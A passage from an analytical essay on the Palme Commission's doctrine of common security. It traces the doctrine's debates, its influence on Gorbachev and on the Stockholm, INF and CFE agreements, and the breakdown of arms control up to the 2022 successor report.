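Verification can raise the estimate too, and it also reduces the loss from being wrong. Suppose inspectors discover a secret build-up early enough for the deceived state to recover part of its position, so that it gets 1.5 instead of 1. Restraint is then worth 1.5 + 2.5*p*, and it is the better choice once *p* exceeds one third. If the discovery comes so early that the deceived state gets 2, as much as if it had been building all along, restraint is never the worse choice. This is a numerical version of Jervis's 1978 argument about states that can survive being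 cheated for a while.

The Palme Commission's claim also depends on verification in a less obvious way, because a rival can respond only to a build-up it knows about. A state that could arm in secret might keep its lead long enough to use it, and its payoff would be closer to 5 than to 3. Where nobody can detect new weapons, the two states may be back in the prisoner's dilemma even if both accept everything the Commission said about open arms races.

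### Is mutual deterrence already a shared interest?

In September 1983, the day after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, SIPRI opened a conference to examine common security critically. Rothschild described the debate in the 1984 yearbook, and SIPRI published the main papers in its 1985 volume. Several participants saw no need for a new doctrine. The American strategist Thomas Schelling defined deterrence as a situation in which sensible leaders of major countries would hardly even contemplate war, and he thought it was "alive and well" and unlikely to be replaced within the century. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, said that some fear was probably healthy in international affairs because it made governments careful.

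If both superpowers wanted to avoid nuclear war and deterrence prevented one, they already had a common interest and a way to serve it. Governments have continued to affirm that interest without adopting common security. In January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States jointly repeated what Reagan had said forty years before, that nobody can win a nuclear war (Luebkemeier, 2025).

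One reply at the conference was that deterrence requires more trust than its defenders admit. The philosopher Sissela Bok argued that nuclear powers distrust each other to a degree that would once have seemed pathological, yet have to rely on the rationality and competence of everyone who controls the weapons. She thought that expecting this to last took a great leap of faith. Rothschild was not sure that the superpowers had recently behaved more cautiously around the world than other countries.

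Egon Bahr replied that deterrence, as governments practise it, connects the prevention of war with the ability to fight one, so each side wants every option its rival has and, if possible, a better one. Because deterrence discourages attack but not building weapons, two states can deter each other for decades while both keep building, and in the example each then receives 2 instead of 4. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, thought a modest number of well-protected weapons would be enough to deter much larger forces. But several participants doubted that any government would settle for so few, because its critics would call the policy imprudent.

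Defenders of deterrence can reasonably accept that mutual restraint would be better and still prefer an arms competition that has not led to war, because a state that shows restraint alone gets a payoff of 1. They disagree with Bahr mainly about how likely the rival is to show restraint and how often deterrence would fail, and the conference could not settle either question.

Other critics thought that common security resembled deterrence too closely. Martin Saeter, a Norwegian scholar, objected to parity as a goal because it would keep attention on military strength and help to preserve the two blocs. Vitalij Zhurkin, a Soviet participant, argued that parity reduced the danger of war. Saeter's objection has some force, because two states can be equal whether they both restrain their forces or both build them up, and parity alone does not move them from building to restraint. Some participants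 also feared that a doctrine centred on nuclear war would reinforce the superpowers' dominance and could make conventional wars more likely elsewhere.

### Rivals that want more than safety

The payoffs can also be used to measure the risk of reassuring a rival that prefers gain to safety. Suppose one state values its own superiority at 3 while its rival still values superiority at 5, because the rival expects to use it to win concessions. The rival will always build. A government that cannot tell which kind of rival it faces must estimate the probability that the rival wants only safety. Even if every rival of that kind were certain to restrain, the government should restrain only if its estimate is at least one half.

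Relative gains create the same difficulty. A lone builder that receives 3 while its rival receives 1 is two points ahead. If its government values each point of lead at more than half a point of its own welfare, it will prefer building alone to the 4 it would get from mutual restraint.

Alois Mertes, a minister of state in the West German foreign ministry, worried about gains of this kind. He told the conference that the risk of nuclear war in Europe was close to zero, but that without a credible balance between the superpowers, West Germany might start to adjust its policies to Soviet wishes before anyone threatened it. If he was right, a state can profit from superiority without fighting, so superiority can be useful even though nobody can win a nuclear war. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, makes the related argument that present-day Russia will be deterred only when it sees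 that Europe has military forces and is determined to use them.

Møller's answer was to choose forces that are safe against either sort of rival, so that a government does not have to know which it faces. Under what he calls non-offensive defence, a country organizes its army to hold its own territory and gives up most of its ability to invade others. Such an army can resist a rival that wants to expand, and it gives a frightened rival less to fear. Ideally, each side's defence is stronger than the other's attack. Møller relied partly on a rule of thumb that a prepared defender can stop an attempted breakthrough with a third of the attacker's strength. He added that the rule applies to single engagements, and that it does not apply to whole campaigns or to battles in which the attacker achieves surprise.

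He also acknowledged that the original argument may not extend beyond the superpowers and their closest allies. Writing in 1996, he saw no obvious reason why China could not decisively defeat Vietnam, or Russia defeat Estonia. In such cases the stronger state may have good reason to value superiority at 5, and the weaker one needs a strong defence or powerful friends more than an agreement. Non-offensive defence does not help against nuclear missiles either, since no army can hold territory against them.

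### What to do in a crisis

Common security relies on reassuring rivals, which gives governments little guidance once a crisis has started. If troops are gathering across the border, calling up reserves may frighten a nervous rival into attacking, but holding back may encourage an aggressive one. Rothschild saw this tension in the doctrine itself, because building confidence means reducing the threat of force, while deterrence means making that threat credible. Mertes illustrated the tension with proposals for a barrier between conventional and nuclear war. He expected any such barrier to make a conventional war look feasible but be too weak to stop it from becoming nuclear.

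The Norwegian defence specialist Johan Jørgen Holst suggested measures to take before a crisis. His plan for Europe combined a zone without battlefield nuclear weapons, like the one the Palme Commission had proposed, with limits on tanks, some kinds of air power and bridging equipment, which an advancing army needs to cross rivers. If neither side can attack at short notice, leaders have less reason to act first and more time to find out what the other side is doing. They would still have to decide whether to mobilize in a crisis, but waiting would be less dangerous.

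Deterrence gives a clearer rule, which is to make plain what an attacker would suffer, but the rule is harder to follow than it sounds because a threat to retaliate works only if the rival believes it will be left alone if it holds back. A commentary from HCSS therefore says that assurance must accompany deterrence. It defends American promises about what the United States would not do over Ukraine because, it argues, they helped prevent a wider war, even though they weakened deterrence of the invasion itself. Toda Peace Institute's *NATO Deterrence and the Ukrainian Conflict* adds that unstable deployments can invite the use of the weapons they are meant to deter. The British historian Michael Howard argued in the 1980s that governments must also weigh deterrence against the need to reassure their own citizens. Internationale Politik Quarterly has revived his argument to warn that measures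 meant to strengthen deterrence can frighten the people they are supposed to protect.

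## Did common security change late Cold War arms control?

Between 1986 and 1990, governments in East and West concluded three agreements that went further than earlier arms accords. The Stockholm Document opened military exercises to foreign inspectors, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a class of missiles, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set equal limits on tanks and other heavy weapons. Their terms closely matched the Palme Commission's principles, but governments often act in line with a principle for other reasons. Whether the commission deserves credit depends on how its ideas reached Soviet leaders, who made most of the concessions, and on how well other causes explain the same decisions.

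### From the commission to Moscow

Georgy Arbatov was the most direct link. He founded the Institute of the USA and Canada in Moscow and advised Soviet leaders from Brezhnev to Gorbachev, according to The Moscow Times' *A True Perestroika Scholar* (2010). In *Egon Bahr, (common security idea) 1994*, the Canadian sociologist Metta Spencer recorded Bahr's account of how Arbatov used this access.

Bahr said that Palme asked him in late 1980 to work out rules for security in the nuclear age. He reasoned that if neither side could win a nuclear war, a potential enemy became a partner in one's own security. This went against so much history that he left the paper on his desk for two months, then asked the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker to look for a mistake. Palme took the idea to the commission, which accepted it unanimously after a long argument. Arbatov later told Bahr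 that he had explained the discussions to Gorbachev after each meeting, and that Gorbachev came to think of the ideas as his own. When Bahr met Gorbachev in the spring of 1985, a few weeks after Gorbachev took power, Gorbachev explained common security to him as if he had invented it.

The story is plausible, but it rests on memory. Bahr was speaking nine years after the meeting, hedged his dates and regarded himself as the author of the idea. He knew of the briefings only from Arbatov, who had reason to stress his own importance. Gorbachev had been the party secretary for agriculture. The historian David Holloway notes in *Moving to Globalization* that Gorbachev had no formal responsibility for foreign policy before 1985. He began serious talks with foreign leaders only in 1983, so an informal tutor would have been useful to him. But Arbatov had also advised Brezhnev, under whom Soviet policy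 did not change in this way, so Gorbachev himself probably mattered more than the briefings.

Bahr's party, the West German Social Democrats, had been in opposition since October 1982 and could not negotiate for the country, but it could talk to communist parties. In 1985 it drafted a plan with East Germany's ruling party for a zone without chemical weapons. In October 1986 the two parties drafted another for a corridor without battlefield nuclear weapons, extending 150 kilometres on each side of the border. The corridor closely followed the Palme Commission's proposal, but neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact adopted it.

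The conversations probably mattered more than the plans. Bahr said he told Gorbachev that extra nuclear weapons added nothing while mutual assured destruction lasted, and that West Europeans feared the Soviet lead in conventional forces. He reported these talks to Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, who urged other Western governments to take Gorbachev seriously. In February 1986 Gorbachev told his party's congress that communists and social democrats would both gain from an unbiased look at each other's views.

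Soviet research institutes worked on the military detail. *Beyond pleasant lunches*, by the American defence researcher Charles Knight (2026), follows one set of papers. In January 1987 an attaché at the Soviet embassy in Bonn invited Lutz Unterseher, who ran a West German network on alternative defence policy, to lunch and asked for his unpublished work. Unterseher had worked out how an army could hold territory without being able to invade its neighbours, including which weapons it would need and what they would cost. Andrei Kokoshin, the deputy director of Arbatov's institute, was studying the same question with General Valentin Larionov of the General Staff Academy. The American political scientist Matthew Evangelista interviewed Kokoshin in 1990 and concluded that Unterseher's work had particularly influenced him.

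Kokoshin and Larionov gave these ideas a Russian precedent by reviving the writings of Aleksandr Svechin, a Soviet general who had argued for defensive strategy in the 1920s and 1930s. Knight considers this shrewd, because many Soviet officers had fought against Germany and would have resented German advice on how to organize an army.

Knight, a friend of Unterseher, found no clear evidence that Kokoshin or Larionov briefed Gorbachev, and could not determine who in Moscow had ordered the papers. The lunches in Bonn began a year after Gorbachev announced his new policy, so the papers cannot have prompted it, though they might have influenced his later troop cuts.

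### Gorbachev's wording in early 1986

On 15 January 1986 the Soviet Union proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of 1999. In his formal statement as party leader, *Заявление Генерального секретаря ЦК КПСС М.С.Горбачева*, Gorbachev (1986) called this a problem for all humanity, which states could and must solve "only jointly". Over five to eight years the two superpowers would halve the nuclear weapons that could reach each other's territory, keep no more than 6,000 warheads each on those that remained, and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. The other nuclear powers would join by 1990, and from 1995 all would destroy their remaining nuclear weapons.

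Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet soil and extended a Soviet halt to nuclear tests by three months. He argued that cuts alone would not end the danger, because governments could go on improving the weapons they kept. The Palme Commission had given much the same reason for a complete test ban.

On 25 February Gorbachev explained the reasoning behind the plan to the 27th congress of the Soviet Communist Party. In the Russian text from the Gorbachev Foundation (1986), he said that modern weapons left no state any hope of protecting itself by military and technical means alone. Security between the Soviet Union and the United States "can only be mutual", he said, and security worldwide could only be universal. He argued that nobody could win a nuclear war or the arms race, and that security could not rest for ever on the fear of retaliation. He wanted to limit armed forces to what he called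 reasonable sufficiency, and said that disarmament was impossible without verification.

This is very nearly the commission's argument, in the same order, although Gorbachev said "mutual" and "universal" where the commission had said "common". The commission had also declined to assign blame for the arms race, while Gorbachev called the United States the engine of militarism. He added that American conduct still determined how far Soviet forces could be cut, and that Moscow would accept no less security than the United States had. Holloway observes that the idea of mutual security was by then widely, though not universally, shared around the world. So the wording is good evidence of what Gorbachev believed, or wanted others to think he believed, but weak evidence of where he learned it.

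Many Western readers thought nothing had changed. In *Gorbachev and the 27th Soviet Party Congress Say Nyet to Change* (1986), a visiting fellow at the conservative Heritage Foundation judged that the Soviet system remained fiercely resistant to change. This view was reasonable in April 1986, when Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, at its government's invitation in Gorbachev's account, and he had not yet given up any weapon that Western governments feared.

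### The Stockholm Document

The first practical test of Gorbachev's words came at a conference in Stockholm, where 35 states had been negotiating about military exercises in Europe since January 1984. The conference grew out of the 1975 Helsinki agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, not from the Palme Commission. An army can use an exercise to hide preparations for an attack, and a nervous neighbour can mistake a genuine exercise for such preparations. Soviet governments had long regarded foreign inspection as a way to spy on them.

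In his January statement, Gorbachev suggested leaving naval exercises, the most difficult issue, for a later stage of the conference. In August, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, announced in Stockholm that the Soviet Union would accept inspectors on its territory.

The Stockholm Document, dated 19 September 1986, required each state to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers from all the other states if at least 17,000 troops took part. A state that doubted another's account could demand an inspection. The other state had to admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours, but did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. American officers first used this right in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

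Of the three agreements, this one came closest to common security in method, because it cut no forces and instead made intentions easier to read. According to Van Oudenaren's *The Tradition of Change in Soviet Foreign Policy*, Soviet officials attributed their acceptance of inspectors to Gorbachev's "new political thinking", which included "mutual security". This public explanation was convenient but risky, because it gave Western governments a standard by which to judge the next Soviet decision.

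### Reykjavik and the problem of linkage

The Palme Commission had asked governments to keep arms talks separate from other political disputes. The negotiations on medium-range missiles provide a test, because the Soviet position on linkage changed several times within fourteen months. The main obstacle was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence research programme that Reagan had announced in 1983.

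| Date | Soviet terms for removing medium-range missiles from Europe |
|---|---|
| 15 January 1986 | First stage of a larger plan, whose cuts in long-range weapons required a ban on space weapons |
| 25 February 1986 | A separate agreement, without a direct link to long-range or space weapons |
| 11–12 October 1986 | Only in a package with cuts in long-range weapons and limits on SDI |
| 28 February 1987 | A separate agreement |

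The October package was the Soviet offer at Reykjavik, where Reagan and Gorbachev discussed giving up nuclear weapons altogether. Gorbachev accepted terms that Moscow had long resisted. British and French weapons would not count in the balance, although the Palme Commission had thought they should, and the Soviet Union would cut its missiles in Asia. Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the Soviet defence ministry agreed to these concessions only because the package tied them to limits on SDI. Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

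The link made sense for long-range weapons, because the more missiles the Soviet Union gave up, the more an American shield would threaten its ability to retaliate. But the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe could not reach the United States, so giving them up did not make an American shield more dangerous. To gain leverage over the shield, Moscow was holding back an agreement that would remove the Pershing II missiles it feared.

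Several people pressed Gorbachev to untie the package. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom he had just released from internal exile, argued for it at a forum in Moscow. Soviet scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev did not believe that SDI could work, and Gorbachev's fear of it had faded by early 1987. On 25 February his adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memorandum that dealt mainly with American politics. Yakovlev argued that, with the Republican right strong and a presidential election coming, Gorbachev had to sign a separate INF agreement soon if he wanted a treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was in office. The Politburo, the party's ruling body, approved the proposal the next day.

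The outcome supports the commission's case against linkage, but only indirectly. Once the two governments separated the missiles in Europe from SDI, they finished a treaty in about nine months. They did not sign one on long-range weapons until July 1991, after Soviet negotiators had dropped the link to missile defence in those talks too. However, the commission had objected to making arms talks depend on a rival's conduct elsewhere, such as the invasion of Afghanistan, while the Reykjavik package tied one arms question to another. The argument that finally persuaded Gorbachev was also about the American electoral calendar.

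Americans also practised linkage. Gorbachev complained to the party congress that Reagan's reply to his January plan had tied cuts in long-range weapons to Soviet acceptance of SDI, unilateral cuts in Soviet conventional forces, and regional conflicts. But according to the historian Stephan Kieninger, George Shultz, the American secretary of state from 1982, abandoned linkage, which had ended almost all contact with the Soviets after they invaded Afghanistan. Shultz dealt with arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and bilateral relations side by side, so that a quarrel over one would not stop work on the rest. This was closer to what the commission had meant. Kieninger traces Shultz's approach to his training as an economist and compares it with American diplomacy in 1968, when the Vietnam War did not prevent the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

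### The INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, agreeing to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles (889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range) and the United States had destroyed 846, for a total of 2,692. Each side could remove and keep the nuclear charges, so the treaty did not reduce the number of bombs.

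Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but both sides ended at zero. The commission's principle of parity requires this when one side starts with more. The treaty is also a clear case of a government ignoring relative gains. Gorbachev would have rejected it if he had judged it by how many weapons each side gave up. He and the officers who supported him judged it by the danger that remained, and they most wanted to remove the Pershing II because it could reach Soviet targets quickly.

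One of the weapons Gorbachev gave up was the Oka, or SS-23, a mobile missile that the Soviet army had only recently deployed. It had flown 400 kilometres in tests, which was below the treaty's lower range limit. Shultz insisted on including it and said that the United States would otherwise have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev agreed at a meeting on 14 April 1987, after keeping Akhromeyev away until the subject was closed. Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, called the decision a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. The army eventually destroyed 239 Okas.

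The treaty's inspection rules were the strictest the superpowers had ever accepted. In March 1987 the Soviet side had offered inspections at any time and in any place, which was more than the American government would allow on its own territory, and the final terms were narrower. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, sent inspectors to confirm them, and watched each other destroy the missiles. Each side could then make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. Inspectors also lived outside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and at Magna in Utah, to check what left it. Reagan's ambassador in Moscow, Jack Matlock, saw the Soviet change on verification as a symbol of growing trust.

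Even after offering inspections anywhere, the Soviet government considered giving the Americans a false range for the Oka, a missile it had already agreed to destroy. On 16 October 1987 the small group that ran Soviet arms policy discussed what to tell the Americans about it. A background paper, which Savranskaya and Blanton found in the files of Central Committee official Vitaly Kataev, gave the missile's real range as up to 600 kilometres, with one modification, and recommended that the Soviet side continue to declare 400. The commission had wanted agreements that did not depend on trust, and this episode is a good argument for them. The treaty lasted until 2019.

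### Troop cuts and the CFE Treaty

The Palme Commission's proposals for Europe depended on a balance of conventional forces, which Soviet policy addressed last. On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would unilaterally reduce its armed forces by 500,000 men. He would withdraw 50,000 troops and six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained for assault landings and river crossings, and reorganize the remaining troops for defence.

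The choice of units matters more than the numbers, because an invader would need these forces, like the bridging equipment that Holst had wanted to limit. Gorbachev was giving Western governments evidence of Soviet intentions that would have been hard to fake. Holloway considers Gorbachev's speech the final breakthrough with Western leaders, many of whom had distrusted his motives until then. Six days before the speech, analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency had predicted bold and possibly unilateral Soviet moves, which they described as a greater challenge for the West.

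Common security did not strictly require such a unilateral step. The commission had recommended negotiated limits that each side could check, and a state that restrains itself alone takes a risk. The risk to the Soviet Union was small because it had far more tanks than it needed for defence. According to Knight, Unterseher was one of the few people in the West who argued that one side might cut first and invite the other to follow. Kokoshin and Larionov mentioned the idea in an article that year, citing West European specialists who thought the West could safely take the first step.

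Talks on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) opened in Vienna in March 1989, and 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. Between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, each side could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No country could hold more than about a third of the combined total. The signatories exchanged detailed data every year. Hosts could not refuse inspections of declared sites, and inspectors could also ask to see other places.

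In substance, this was the treaty that the Palme Commission had wanted concluded before the end of 1982, but it covered a much larger area. It set parity as the goal and limited the weapons that an invader needs most. It came too late to test whether active rivals could reach parity, because by November 1990, when it was signed, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, Germany had united and Soviet troops were preparing to go home. Before the signing, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and vehicles east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

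### Other explanations

The Soviet General Staff had reached the commission's first premise on its own. Internal studies in 1968 and 1972 concluded that nuclear war would wreck Soviet plans for Europe. The plans assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day, but on a nuclear battlefield they could not have managed 50, and most would have died of radiation. The planners could not say so openly, because under party doctrine any war with capitalism would end in victory.

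The General Staff also wrote the nuclear abolition plan of January 1986. Akhromeyev and a few colleagues began work on it in the spring of 1985, with help from the diplomat Georgy Kornienko, and showed it to Gorbachev at the end of the year. Savranskaya and Blanton report that its drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, and expected a propaganda advantage. General Viktor Starodubov recalled that Akhromeyev also calculated that, if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could make full use of its conventional superiority, which was close to the reverse of common security. When Arbatov presented the plan to the Palme Commission in Delhi that winter, Bahr told him that it needed an addition on conventional forces. Arbatov agreed and said that one would follow.

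The plan is therefore not evidence that Moscow had adopted the commission's ideas. But Gorbachev used it for purposes the generals had not intended. His spokesman Andrei Grachev thought that by adopting their plan, Gorbachev trapped them into supporting deep cuts. They might have resisted the same cuts if a civilian adviser had proposed them. Within two years Gorbachev was overruling Akhromeyev on the Oka missile.

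The economy gave any Soviet leader a strong reason to reduce military spending. Knight estimates that this spending took 15 to 25 per cent of national output, and Holloway adds stagnation, backward technology and a costly war in Afghanistan. Economic pressure explains the cuts in conventional forces better than it explains the INF Treaty, because divisions were expensive to maintain, while the missiles were already in place. Destroying the Oka missiles was also expensive. Economic weakness could also have led to cheaper measures that reassured nobody, such as quietly shrinking the army at home while keeping tank divisions in Germany.

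Strong evidence supports the view that Western pressure changed Soviet policy. Before NATO deployed its missiles, Soviet leaders repeatedly turned down compromises. In 1982 they rejected an informal plan by the two chief negotiators for 75 launchers each in Europe and no Pershing IIs. In March 1983 Reagan offered equal numbers of warheads, between 50 and 450, which they also refused. Kieninger reports that they were counting on NATO to lose its nerve. After the deployment they eventually accepted Reagan's original demand for none of these missiles. If the United States had followed the commission's advice and offered restraint in 1983, the Soviets might well have kept the SS-20s.

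The timing fits this explanation less well. The missiles arrived in November 1983, and Moscow's first response was to leave the talks. Its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had produced the opposite of what Washington intended. Andropov and Chernenko, Gorbachev's two predecessors, faced the same missiles and conceded nothing. Gorbachev's concessions increased as his fear of SDI declined, which is hard to explain if that fear was driving them. Pressure seems to have made the SS-20 a bad investment, but a Soviet leader still had to recognize this and be willing to admit it.

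Reagan was part of the cause. He thought nuclear weapons immoral and wanted to abolish them, and he took Gorbachev's January plan seriously when most of his own officials did not. "We'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down," he wrote in his diary. Shultz told his arms control staff that the president thought a world without nuclear weapons "a hell of a good idea". All the allied governments except Helmut Kohl's in Bonn opposed abolition, and Reagan's reply on 22 February took up only the part of the plan on medium-range missiles. A different president might have dropped that part too. Reagan agreed with the Palme Commission that nobody could win a nuclear war, but he rejected its view that no defence against missiles was possible. Disagreement over missile defence kept him and Gorbachev from a larger agreement at Reykjavik.

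Shultz approached the Soviet Union patiently. In early 1983 he began meeting Dobrynin every week, and in February he brought him to the White House for a two-hour conversation with Reagan. That spring he proposed new consulates and a cultural agreement, and negotiated over grain sales, while Reagan was calling the Soviet Union an evil empire. None of these steps limited any weapons, but they gave the two governments a working relationship before Gorbachev could make any offers.

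### What can ideas explain?

Political scientists have argued over this case because the Soviet Union gave up so much without losing a war. In his 1994 article *Ideas do not float freely*, which Knight quotes at length, Thomas Risse-Kappen argued that ideas such as common security and reasonable sufficiency came partly from American arms control supporters, West European peace researchers and parties of the left. Through contacts with Soviet institutes, these ideas reached Gorbachev, who had no settled views on foreign policy and needed a coherent policy. Without such a leader, they would have had no effect. Risse-Kappen noted that Soviet civilian experts were at first hostile to Western proposals for defensive forces and published more sympathetic views only after Gorbachev came to power.

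Evangelista, in *The paradox of state strength* (1995), studied the Soviet Union to learn when foreign activists succeed. He found that an international network of disarmament advocates had considerable influence on Soviet policy towards nuclear tests and missile defence, and thought the same was true of broader ideas such as common security. The centralized state gave activists few ways to reach policymakers, but a leader whom they convinced could act on their advice. As Soviet politics opened up after 1989, the activists could speak more freely but achieved less. Evangelista's strongest cases are technical ones, where scientists such as Velikhov had knowledge that politicians lacked.

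Jeff Checkel's *Ideas, Institutions, and the Gorbachev Foreign Policy Revolution* (1993) paid more attention to Moscow. Checkel looked for people who promote a policy and wait for an opening, and found them in institutes such as the Institute of World Economy and International Relations, which Yakovlev headed before he joined Gorbachev's staff. The opening came when a new leader was looking for answers to problems he had inherited. On this account, the ideas could have been available for years without having any effect. Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser Anatoly Chernyaev played down the institutes' part. In his essay in the Hoover Institution's *Gorbachev's Foreign Policy*, he listed the indivisibility of international security among the foundations of the new thinking.

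Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth disagreed with all of them in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000–01). They argued that economic decline, the cost of the Soviet empire and isolation from Western firms' international production networks had made retreat the obvious policy. In their view, new ideas became attractive because they justified a retreat that was already necessary for material reasons. Their best evidence is that Gorbachev's conservative opponents, including senior officers, also wanted to reduce the burden, which suggests that common security did not create the need for retreat.

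Holloway accepts that Gorbachev was responding to weakness but argues that his ideas still mattered. They guided his choices, helped him justify those choices at home and reassured foreign governments about what he would do next. Holloway quotes Gorbachev's adviser Georgi Shakhnazarov, who thought that an old-guard leader in 1985 might have followed a "Chinese variant", with reform at home, a continuing nuclear arms race and greater tension over missiles in Europe.

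The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Brooks and Wohlforth are more convincing on whether the Soviet Union would retreat, a point the General Staff's early studies support, but Holloway better explains how it retreated. Conservatives who agreed that the burden was too heavy still fought the Oka concession for months and saw untying the package as a surrender to Reagan. A leader who cared only about saving money did not need to accept losses twice as large as his rival's or let American inspectors live outside a Soviet missile factory.

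### What the archives support

The Soviet and American records now open to historians support this division, though some details complicate the case for the commission's influence. The most important decision of 1987, to untie the Reykjavik package, followed a memorandum about American elections. One of the clearest statements of the security dilemma that Gorbachev is known to have taken to heart came from Margaret Thatcher, who had no sympathy with the peace movement. In March 1987 she told him that Europeans felt threatened by Soviet forces in Europe and remembered the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. He was moved, and repeated her point several times to the Politburo.

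The General Staff's archives remain closed, and the files of the former Warsaw Pact countries only partly make up for them. Historians can document Gorbachev's use of the idea of mutual security from February 1986, his willingness to give up missiles and tanks for it, Yakovlev's advice, and Thatcher's conversation. But the main evidence linking the Palme Commission to Gorbachev is still Bahr's recollection of what Arbatov told him.

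## Does the idea survive Russia's invasion of Ukraine?

The leaders of 34 states adopted the *Charter of Paris for a New Europe* (1990) at a summit of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the forum behind the 1975 Helsinki agreement. The charter declared that "security is indivisible", so that no state could be safe apart from the others. In 1992 the CSCE's members promised not to strengthen their own security at the expense of others. The CSCE became a permanent body, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), in 1995. In the OSCE's *Charter for European Security* (1999), its members undertook to follow "the concept of common and comprehensive security". More than fifty states, including Russia and the United States, had now officially adopted the Palme Commission's term.

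By then the term meant something different. The commission had written for rivals who would keep their opposing beliefs, but the leaders in Paris promised to build democracy "as the only system of government of our nations". Graef and Kühn (2022), in *A Letter from Moscow*, consider this a large and often unacknowledged change from 1975, when East and West agreed on principles without agreeing on politics. Governments that expect to become alike can make promises more easily than enemies can, but those promises give them little guidance if one of them takes another course.

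The hopes of 1990 faded within a decade as the Soviet Union collapsed and wars broke out in the Balkans and in former Soviet republics, according to the OSCE Network of Think Tanks and Academic Institutions. Gromyko (2020), a Russian scholar of European politics, argued that these hopes had not been naive, because many people on both sides of the Iron Curtain, perhaps most, had shared them.

### The end of the arms treaties

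| Treaty | Start of the breakdown | End |
|---|---|---|
| INF (1987) | 2014: the United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation | 2 August 2019: the United States withdraws |
| CFE (1990) | December 2007: Russia suspends its participation | 7 November 2023: Russia withdraws and NATO members suspend the treaty |
| New START (2010) | February 2023: Russia suspends its participation | 5 February 2026: the treaty expires |

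In 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, which Russia denied. President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, and his government gave six months' notice the following February, as Gassert, Geiger and Wentker recount in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, called a Russian violation only the "most plausible assessment". The United States and Russia also had reason to dislike the treaty because it kept them from matching the medium-range missiles of China and North Korea, which had never joined it.

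The INF Treaty's remarkable inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. American officials later dated the first tests of the disputed missile to 2008, when there were no inspectors to look for it. The United States detected the missile by other means but couldn't make Russia give it up. The treaty's failure is therefore weak evidence against inspections, but it does show that detecting a violation is useful only if the other side can respond in a way that makes cheating unattractive.

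The CFE Treaty broke down more slowly. Governments revised it in 1999 for a Europe without the Warsaw Pact, as Remler (2019) describes, but NATO members refused to ratify the new version until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. This resembled the linkage that the Palme Commission had opposed. NATO had a better case than most governments that practise it, though, because the troops were the kind of forces the treaty covered and Russia had promised in Istanbul to withdraw them.

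New START, which Barack Obama and the Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In another clear case of linkage, Vladimir Putin cited Western help for Ukraine when he suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. His government said it would still respect the numerical limits, much as both superpowers had respected SALT II without ratifying it. The treaty allowed only one extension, of five years. When that ran out, no treaty limited the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

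Two of the three treaties were thus failing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Supporters of common security can say that governments had given up the idea years before the war, so the war did not test it. Critics can reply that the idea was designed for rivals and is of little use to them if governments drop it as soon as relations worsen.

### The 2022 report

In February 2020, Anna Sundström, head of the Olof Palme International Center in Stockholm, and Philip Jennings of the International Peace Bureau conceived a successor to the Palme Commission's 1982 report. The Center published *Common Security 2022: For Our Shared Future* (2022) with the International Peace Bureau and the International Trade Union Confederation. The three organizations held seven online debates between June 2021 and February 2022. According to Sundström (2022), the report launched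 on 21 April 2022, eight weeks after the invasion.

Their advisory commission had 18 members, none of them Ukrainian. The one Russian was Alexey Gromyko, director of the Institute of Europe at the Russian Academy of Sciences. Other members included Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand; Jan Eliasson, a Swedish former deputy secretary-general of the United Nations; and Tong Zhao, a Chinese specialist on nuclear weapons. The two Americans came from the International Peace Bureau and the trade union movement.

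Clark was the only former head of government involved in the new report, while Palme's commission had five former leaders. No member had the access in Washington or Moscow that Vance and Arbatov had. The publishers added that the text did not necessarily reflect every member's opinions, whereas the members of Palme's commission had signed their 1982 report and recorded their disagreements in footnotes and comments. The new report is therefore weaker evidence that people from rival countries could agree.

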